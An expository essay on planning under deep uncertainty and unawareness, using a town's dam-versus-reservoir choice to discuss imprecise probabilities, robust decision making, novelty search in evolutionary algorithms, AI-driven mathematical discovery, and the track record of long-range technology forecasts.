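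DiGiovanni replies to such appeals that people cannot simply see which action has better total consequences. They have to weigh the consequences, and there are too many for an intuition about the result to be reliable. This is a fair objection when the effects span the whole cosmos, but for effects over 40 years, the town can look at how older dams have turned out to check whether early benefits predict later ones.

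Another objection is that people with incomparable options can be led into a loss. Suppose the town has the reservoir with the grant worth 2. It may swap this for the dam, since neither is better, and then swap the dam for the reservoir without the grant. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the town 2 worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a planner should judge each choice without regard to earlier ones. He finds that principle much less plausible than his own premise. A town that rejects it can refuse the second swap because it has already made the first.

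Several critics argue that people make better decisions in practice when they use precise probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because judging a method by its average results over past decisions amounts to assuming a precise distribution over the decisions it will face. But this objection is weaker for the town than for the altruist. If towns that used precise forecasts had chosen better water systems, that record would be some reason to use such forecasts again, at least over similar periods.

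### Attacks on the decision rule

Other entrants accepted ranges of probability but rejected the rule that every distribution must agree. Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that a single outlying distribution can block a preference that all the others strongly support. In the water example, a grant that added 4.8 to the reservoir's value would leave the options unranked, but one that added 4.9 would make the reservoir strictly better. Vinding finds it implausible that such a small change should matter so much when larger ones make no difference.

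He suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths, so a score of 1 means the ranges no longer overlap. The reservoir's midpoint is 71.3 and the dam's is 68.3, so the reservoir scores about 0.35.

DiGiovanni worries that the ends of the ranges are too vague for this. If the town had put the upper limit for q at 0.15 instead of 0.30, the dam would have had the higher midpoint. Clifton objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the midpoint ranking. Vinding accepts that this can happen, but says the formula is only one simple example of a graded rule. He also thinks the unanimity rule has worse consequences.

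The winning entry, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), uses the unanimity rule to argue against DiGiovanni's conclusion. Suppose bet A pays 100 if some claim is true, bet B pays 100 if it is false, and option C pays 40 for certain. If the probability of the claim could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, neither bet is better than C under every distribution. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability, so it is better than C under every distribution. The rule therefore does justify some preferences. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

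It is hard to tell which actions these are. Thornley proposed comparing each action with its close neighbours, such as a donation of $5.00 with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. He conceded in the comments that this test does not work, because a donation can fail to beat its neighbours without being worse than either. Clifton added that an action that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another. In the town's case the rule excludes neither plan, because the dam is best when q is low and the reservoir is best when q is high.

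In his entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Jim Buhler asks where the line falls between an understanding good enough to act on and one too coarse to trust. By DiGiovanni's test, an understanding is too coarse if the ranking of options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The town should therefore suspend judgement about the dam and the reservoir if it has no better reason for one value of q than another between 0.02 and 0.30, but it should still mend its only water main. The test doesn't imply that no action is better than any other, but it does call for suspending judgement on some fairly ordinary public decisions.

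West (2026) suggests in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people are often unaware of a consequence because they have not had time to work out what follows from what they already know. On this model, they can estimate how much they are missing and reduce it by thinking for longer. The model fits a town that has overlooked an implication of its own surveys better than one waiting for somebody to invent a new kind of membrane.

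### Testing plans against many futures

A council that suspends judgement about which plan is best must still supply water. Policy analysts who face such problems often use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). (Steven Popper is not the philosopher Karl Popper.)

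Robust decision making starts with the plans, whereas the usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan against many futures, which combine different assumptions about things such as growth, costs and technology. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

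One way to compare the plans is by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same future. With the figures used so far, the town could test its plans like this:

| Future | Dam | Reservoir | Dam's regret | Reservoir's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Low demand | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| High demand, cheap desalination | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
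| Low demand, cheap desalination | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The reservoir's largest regret is 30 and the dam's is 40, so the reservoir is the more robust choice by this measure. Another measure, used in robust satisficing, is the number of futures in which a plan does well enough. If the council accepts any result of at least 45, the reservoir passes in all four futures and the dam in only two. With a standard of 75, the dam still passes in two but the reservoir passes in only one. The council must therefore decide what result is acceptable before it can use this method to compare the plans.

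### Adaptive plans

Analysts often find that no fixed plan does well in every future, and that plans that change as events unfold are more robust. An adaptive plan states what the town will do first, what it will watch (the "signposts"), and what would make it change course. The town might build the small reservoir and keep the land for an extension. If demand grows by more than 2 percent a year for three years, it starts designing the extension. If desalinated water becomes cheaper than water from the extension, it drops the extension and considers a desalination plant.

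This plan goes beyond the decision tree in which the town either extends the reservoir in year 15 or leaves it as it is, because it also sets when to reconsider what the options are. It is a version of Popper's piecemeal reform with the triggers for revision fixed in advance.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple computer simulation of a community that benefits from releasing pollution into a lake. Above some unknown level of pollution, the lake fills with algae and may never recover. They compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary strategy, and the strategies favoured by three versions of robust decision making. One version gives up some performance under the best estimate in return for less sensitivity to mistaken assumptions. Another favours plans with acceptable results over a wide range of futures,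 and the third favours plans that keep options open.

The three robust versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a rich enough set of options. If the town knows the odds fairly well, it gives up expected utility for protection it does not need, and if it has only two plans, there may be no robust one. The simulation also concerns uncertainty rather than unawareness, because the planners know that there is a threshold and what happens beyond it, but not where it is.

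### A rule of rational choice or a shortcut

Defenders of robust satisficing might claim that rationality requires it under deep uncertainty, or only that it is a practical way to reach good decisions. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the first claim and ask whether the rule tacitly depends on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. A plan that succeeds in 90 percent of simulated futures is safer than one that succeeds in 50 percent only if its successes are not concentrated in very unlikely futures. If the town's analysts generated nine futures with high demand for every one with low demand, the dam would meet the standard of 45 in 90 percent of the simulated futures.

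Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for acceptable results instead of seeking the best plan by a standard that rewards robustness. They consider answers from decision theory and voting theory. In voting theory, each future can be treated as a voter who approves of every plan that does well enough in it. This helps explain why a planner might count the futures in which a plan's results are acceptable, but the analyst still has to choose which futures to include.

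Different standards of robustness can also favour different plans. When q lies between 0.02 and 0.30, the dam's lowest expected utility is 68.0 and the reservoir's is 63.2, so a planner who wants the best worst case chooses the dam. The dam's largest expected regret over the same range is 10.8 and the reservoir's is 4.9, so a planner who wants to limit regret chooses the reservoir. Each planner has added a rule for dealing with the range instead of assigning a probability to q, and the evidence does not determine which rule to add.

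Robust satisficing is easier to defend as a shortcut, because the defence can rest on results. DiGiovanni replies to defenders of heuristics that pointing out that a heuristic favours a plan does not explain why the plan should have better consequences, and the same applies here. For the town, the explanation might be that demand forecasts are often wrong and that the reservoir performs tolerably when they are. The town can check this against the history of other water systems.

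### Futures that nobody imagined

The table of regrets contains only futures that somebody thought of. If the analysts had never heard of desalination, they would have tested only the first two futures, and the largest regret would have been 30 for both plans. Adding desalination favoured the reservoir. Suppose they now think of a future in which people find valuable new uses for a large lake, making the dam worth 120 and the reservoir 70. The reservoir's largest regret rises to 50, and the dam becomes the more robust plan. A computer can generate thousands of combinations of the assumptions it is given, but varying demand and the price of desalination more finely would not have produced this future.

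DiGiovanni's point about biased samples therefore applies to robust decision making as much as to expected utility. Passing every test shows only that a plan withstands the futures on the list. The town needs some reason to think that the missing futures would do similar harm before it can conclude that the plan will withstand them too. It may have such a reason, because many different surprises would reach the water system as a change in demand, cost or water quality. A plan that copes with large changes in all three will do so even if nobody foresaw the cause.

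Signposts can work the same way. A signpost that tracks the price of desalinated water detects only the invention the town had in mind, but one that compares the water level and the cost of treatment with the town's predictions can reveal that something is wrong before anybody knows what it is. It might catch the algae that make a lake toxic even if no one had considered them. It would miss a pollutant that nobody measures, and, as with piecemeal reform, a warning about a slow harm could come too late.

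## Searching without a distant objective

A planner who worries about what her list leaves out can also look for it. The town could pay for research into new sources of water, and would then have to decide which projects to fund. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that when a goal is ambitious, choosing whatever seems closest to it is often a mistake. The discoveries that lead to a distant goal may look nothing like it, so a town that funds only the projects that seem closest to producing cheap fresh water could miss them.

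### Deceptive objectives

Their evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms, computer programs that imitate natural selection. Such a program starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best, then repeats the scoring and copying many times. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if following it steers the search away from the goal. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The goal is to get the fingers apart, but pulling tightens the tube, so the fingers must first be pushed together. A search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject that first step because it brings them closer.

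They call the intermediate discoveries stepping stones. Researchers can sometimes get around deception by setting a series of easier tasks, but somebody must know which tasks lead to the goal, and that is less likely when the goal is more ambitious. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, writes that goal-directed methods assume the stepping stones will look more and more like the final objective, but that often they do not.

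Deception comes from the score used to measure progress, not necessarily from the goal. For example, a robot's straight-line distance from the exit of a maze can be a misleading measure of its progress. Distance along the correct route would be a reliable measure, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing the route.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, which they first described in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), rewards candidates for being different and ignores how close they are to the goal. The algorithm, called novelty search, repeats these steps:

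1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this is the place where it stops.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, where k is a number the researchers choose.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
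5. Make altered copies of the highest-scoring candidates and start again.

If x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, the novelty score is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two stopping places. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while one that stops 10, 12 and 14 units away scores about 147, even if it is farther from the exit.

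The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it can stop when one has. Rewarding novelty also gives the search some direction. For example, a simulated two-legged robot learning to move is at first rewarded for falling over in a new way. Once the archive contains most of the ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The maze experiments

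In the main experiments, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze within a time limit. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished, while novelty search scored it by how unusual its final position was. The algorithm was otherwise the same. A third version selected robots at random.

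Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times in each of two enclosed mazes. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit, but in the hard one a robot had to move much farther from the exit before reaching it. They also made 100 runs of the first two methods in a version of the hard maze with two walls removed, so that robots could wander into empty space.

| Runs that reached the exit | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
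|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the medium maze, goal-directed search took about three times as many trials as novelty search, averaging 56,334 compared with 18,274. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than random selection. Novelty search had a smaller advantage in a separate test with the two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from goal-directed search.

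Later experiments showed the same pattern. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent trends, succeeded in 67.

These mazes favour search without an objective, because researchers designed them to be deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze as a metaphor for search in general, in which dead ends stand for solutions that look good but lead nowhere. The experiments show that deceptive problems can defeat goal-directed search, but not how many real problems are deceptive.

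### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search did badly in a maze with two walls missing because a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering farther outside, without learning anything about the maze. Goal-directed search did no better.

Novelty search had trouble because of how many new but useless behaviours it could reach, not because of how detailed the descriptions were. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, novelty search still solved the hard maze reliably. When they described each robot only by its final distance from the exit, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners could then have identical descriptions, so the search lost useful stepping stones.

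Researchers using novelty search still have to choose which features to compare, although they don't have to list the possible discoveries. The researchers recorded where the robot stopped because they knew that the goal was a place, so they would not have noticed a robot that had found a new way to save energy.

Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find rough solutions and a conventional objective to refine them. They report that when another researcher, Mouret, repeated the maze experiment in 2009, searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

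Quality-diversity methods build this combination into the search. The best-known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. In a maze, the cells might be squares of the floor, and the program might keep the robot that reaches each square with the least energy. A candidate competes only with others that behave similarly, so an unusual one can survive even if it scores poorly compared with the whole population.

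*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) tackles deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding variety. In the maze, it divides the floor into regions and treats progress towards the goal in each region as a separate objective. A robot can then succeed in one region even if its total score is low. If this works, ordinary goal-directed search may be weak because it reduces everything to one number, and researchers could fix this without giving up objectives.

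### Discoveries on stated problems

AI systems have recently made discoveries by aiming at a stated goal, which Lehman and Stanley warn against. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores solutions. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the system scores each new version and builds on the promising ones.

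Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes to the code took 15 mutations. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program runs for about five hours and returns a single number, a bound on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. AlphaEvolve searches for programs that lower this number.

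These results refute the idea that a search aimed at a goal cannot find anything new. They are weaker evidence against the claim about deception, because the scores in these problems often improve in small steps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it excels when it can gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise, as Lehman and Stanley would expect.

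According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also balances high scores with variety, using methods such as MAP-Elites or separate populations called islands. Georgiev and colleagues noticed that runs with only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that weaker models produce worse ideas on average but more varied ones.

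High scores can also overstate how much is new. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30 percent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

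People also do not always know the right objective at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They had a goal throughout but had to learn how to state it as a score.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematical proof is a harder test of the claim, because a checker accepts or rejects a finished proof and gives no partial credit. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the 1946 "unit distance" conjecture of Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing hundreds of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

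The research organisation Epoch AI then set up a controlled test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An AI system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and was limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture.

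Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups raised Astra's total to five, after more than $220,000 of computing. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

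One of Astra's five solutions counts against the strongest version of Lehman and Stanley's claim. Erdős asked in 1931 how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Astra disproved his conjecture by constructing a sequence of matrices with special properties and deriving the sets from them. The matrices were a stepping stone that did not look much like the sets, but Astra found them while trying to settle the conjecture.

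It could do so because it did not choose its steps by how closely they resembled the answer. A system trained on a lot of mathematics can have some idea of which tools might help with a problem, just as a person who has seen a finger trap knows to push. Lehman and Stanley's robots had no such knowledge. Their argument is therefore strongest where people know little about how steps lead to results, and weaker where a searcher can draw on what others have learned.

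The Erdős results also don't test part of the claim, because people had posed these problems decades earlier and a computer could check the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom write that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They add that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas. Many of those ideas probably came from mathematicians who were working on something else.

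An unsolved conjecture is like the town's hope for cheap desalination, because people can state the goal in advance and recognise a solution. The results suggest that aiming at such a goal can succeed more often than Lehman and Stanley's slogan implies. They provide little evidence about discoveries that nobody has thought to look for, such as an unsuspected harm from dams.

### Finding options and ranking them

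The maze results do not show that the town should stop ranking its plans by their value, though Deutsch, who puts the creation of knowledge ahead of long-range plans, might welcome them. Novelty search finds new candidates but does not measure which are worth having. If the town scored its plans by novelty, it would choose the water system least like the others, even if that system supplied no water.

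The two tasks also differ in how much a failure matters. Lehman and Stanley's program could try up to 250,000 robots in a run and discard nearly all of them, whereas the town will build one dam or one reservoir, and its residents will have to live with the result.

The case for novelty search rests on comparing expected results. If reaching the exit is worth 100 and failing is worth nothing, novelty search has an expected utility of 97.5 in the hard maze and goal-directed search has 7.5, based on their success rates. A planner who wants to reach the exit should choose novelty search because she expects it to succeed more often.

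Deception can still damage a long-range plan. With a complete decision tree, the town could work backwards from the outcomes and give a step credit for what it leads to, even if it makes things worse at first. But when the tree stops early, the town has to estimate what comes later. The robot's distance from the exit was an estimate of this kind, and in the hard maze it was useless. A town that judged each year's progress by how much water it could store might make the same mistake, seeing no progress in a survey or a trial plant even if these would lead to a better system.

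The results apply most directly to the town's research fund. If the town funded "anything new", it could pay for endless projects that had nothing to do with water, much like the search in the maze with missing walls. If it funded only the projects closest to cheap desalination, it would risk the dead ends of the hard maze. The town could instead ask for new ways to supply, store or save water, and fund the best project of each kind. Whether this would work better than a single large desalination project depends on how deceptive the problem is and how well anyone can predict the results of research.

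## How far discoveries can be forecast

How well anyone can predict the results of research depends on how detailed the prediction must be. A town planning its water supply might forecast only that researchers will find a better way to supply water in the next 40 years. It could add a date, such as year 15, or say what the discovery will be, such as a cheap membrane for desalination. It could also forecast how the discovery will change its plans, such as by making a reservoir a better choice than a dam.

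The argument from growing knowledge directly rules out only forecasts of what a discovery will be and how it will affect a plan. Popper's proof concerns complete predictions of one's own future knowledge, so people may still expect a busy field to produce something, or estimate a date from a record of falling costs. The town most needs to forecast the effect on its plans, but researchers have tested this kind of forecast least.

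### Technology forecasts checked years later

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, studied old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Tauri's analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. Forecasts that extended numerical trends beat those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts beat longer ones.

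In a journal article from the same research programme, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared nine features of forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

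A possible explanation is that experts know which goals are feasible and who is working on them, but the date also depends on money, regulation and suppliers. The town might therefore ask chemists whether cheap desalination is possible, and use past costs to estimate when it may arrive. Both forecasts, however, are about a development that somebody has already identified.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best source on longer horizons. Mullins collected 769 forecasts of events at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event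 came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or about 35 percent. The rate was 37 percent for forecasts about technology and 18 percent for those about the economy.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 40 | 30% |
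| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The low rate for experts may not be typical of experts in general, because nearly all their forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. All the forecasts from qualitative trends likewise came from one NASA report.

Mullins found almost the same success rate for forecasts of ten years (34 percent), 11 to 20 years (33 percent) and more than 20 years (36 percent). Her rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years in either direction but a ten-year forecast by only three, so distant events could be harder to date and still produce the same rate. Her result therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. A forecast that succeeds by this rule may also be useless to a planner. If the town expected cheap desalination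 in year 15 and it arrived in year 19, the forecast would count as a success, but the town might already have paid for the reservoir's extension.

Both studies could score only forecasts precise enough to check. The Tauri Group left out statements such as "robotics will become more important" because they fit almost any future. Of the forecasts that Mullins considered precise enough, 43 percent went unchecked because her team lacked time or evidence. Nobody knows whether those forecasts did better or worse than the rest.

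Even precise forecasts often needed interpretation. The 1964 report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the checkers assumed they had misunderstood the prediction. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the forecast date arrived. Open Philanthropy adds that agencies may stop measuring the quantity being forecast. In such cases the forecaster's categories went out of date, which a simple count of successes and failures does not record well.

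### What the futurists got right

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half of them arrived in time, with wide differences between fields. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes. Reading "very likely" as 90 percent would have greatly overestimated the success rate, but half that figure would have been fairly close.

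Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people whose fame did not depend on successful predictions. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. He asked the firm Arb Research to score the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

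| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky chose the writers by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction, so he did not pick them for their successes. Other choices affect the figures more. Arb covered about a third of the writers' non-fiction. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of that writer's dated predictions. If ambiguous predictions count as failures, the success rates fall to 35 percent for Asimov, 40 percent for Clarke and 28 percent for Heinlein.

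Hit rates also mean little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. One of Heinlein's correct predictions, for example, was that there would be no time travel. Arb's scorers therefore rated each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it, and the table counts 4 and 5 as difficult. These ratings are guesses about what seemed obvious decades ago. Of the 389 predictions that Arb could judge right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated, and 11 of those 18 were correct.

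Some of the successes still count against the strongest version of Popper's and Deutsch's claim. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He didn't know how to build such a phone, but he described its use well enough to help somebody plan a library. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract pure water and metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. A town that had relied on getting its water from these factories would have run short. Even the two better forecasters were wrong about half the time.

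All these rates measure what share of forecasts came true, not what share of discoveries somebody had forecast. A writer who makes ten predictions and gets five right has a hit rate of 50 percent whether the period brought five important discoveries or 500. The discoveries that nobody forecast are the problem for a planner. To count them, researchers would have to list the important discoveries of, say, 1964 to 2014 and look for each one in the forecasts of 1964. None of the studies described here did this.

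Karnofsky also describes two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. The predictions for 2009 were true, or weakly true, about as often as they were false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. One person's record proves little, but it fits the finding that predictions about the more distant future are less accurate.

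### Forecasts over 25 years

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, but the studies so far mostly scored predictions as right or wrong. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored probabilities given by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of a set of countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change.

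The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 and 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast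 as they did for nuclear weapons. Averaging several people's answers helped most in forecasts 25 years ahead.

The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything useful 25 years ahead, but they are much weaker evidence about whether discoveries can be forecast. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period placid. The samples were small, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters also had to judge which countries would acquire a weapon that had existed since 1945. The researchers had listed every country and every kind of change for them, so the forecasters faced uncertainty but not unawareness. The town's demand for water may be a slow-moving quantity like these, but the invention of a new kind of membrane is not.

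### Forecasts of AI progress

AI offers a quicker test because forecasters can learn within a year or two whether they were right. They should also do relatively well on AI, since forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies in both the Tauri Group's study and the related article. New Space Economy suggests that such fields produce long series of measurements, which forecasters can extend.

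Even so, the results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, reports that its median expert expected a score of 14 percent on a hard coding benchmark for 2026, but a model has scored 33 percent. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. Both can happen because a system can improve faster than expected at coding and slower at something else that the definition requires. A planner who had used either forecast in 2025 to decide when to hire or train programmers would since have had to revise the plan, in opposite directions depending on the forecast.

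The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by an investor, makes predictions for the following 12 months and later grades them. By its own count, 53 percent of the 59 predictions graded since 2018 were correct, or 66 percent with partial credit. One success was a 2020 prediction that attention-based neural networks, then mainly used for language, would achieve the best results in computer vision. This prediction identified a technical advance before it happened, but the advance used a technique that already existed.

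Several predictions failed because they got the date or the company wrong. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later it graded this prediction as wrong, but the prediction then came true. The report also lists a prediction about AI on Apple's devices as right about the trend but wrong about the company. Such a forecast could still serve someone deciding whether to build a power station for AI companies, since it would not matter much which company bought the electricity, but someone using it to choose shares could lose a lot.

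These forecasts concern scores, spending and dates, all of which people could describe beforehand. An expert who underestimates a coding score knew which quantity to estimate but got its value wrong. The error is evidence that forecasts of AI need wide ranges, but it is weaker evidence about how often the field produces something nobody had thought to ask about.

### Language models and the results of experiments

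Language models can also forecast research results. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials of 70 American survey experiments and had it simulate the participants' answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in its training data. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one genuine and one with altered results. The models picked the genuine version about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for human experts.

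These are real predictions of research results, and a research fund could use them to decide which trials are worth paying for. But somebody had already designed each experiment and chosen what to measure. In Luo's test the correct answer was also on the page, so a model that guessed at random would have been right half the time. A model that can tell a true result from a false one need not be able to think of the true result unaided. (Checking a proof is likewise easier than finding one.)

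The discovery of Viagra's effect on erections shows the difference between forecasting a trial's result and foreseeing what it might discover. The original trial concerned another condition, so a forecaster would have chosen between "it helps", "it does harm" and "it makes no difference". They could have chosen correctly without knowing anything about the effect that made the drug famous. Including that effect in the list of options would have made the question much easier, but whoever included it would already have had the important idea.

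In a harder test, the model would read a description of an experiment and list possible results with a probability for each. Evaluators would then check whether the list included what the researchers found. The share of experiments whose results were missing from the list would directly measure unawareness. Planners could use that share as the probability of a catch-all in similar experiments, although a figure from six-month trials might not hold for a 40-year plan, and a model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

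### Testing the effect of discoveries on plans

No study described so far asked forecasters how discoveries would change the ranking of a plan's options. Research on public works comes somewhat closer, because it scores forecasts that people used to justify real projects. Planetizen's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* reports Bent Flyvbjerg's finding that half of the traffic forecasts for the road projects he studied were wrong by more than 20 percent, with no improvement in 30 years. Flyvbjerg blamed promoters who exaggerate benefits to get their projects approved, so the errors reflect deliberate exaggeration as well as events that forecasters did not foresee. The errors also concern only projects that were built, so they do not show whether a rejected project would have been better.

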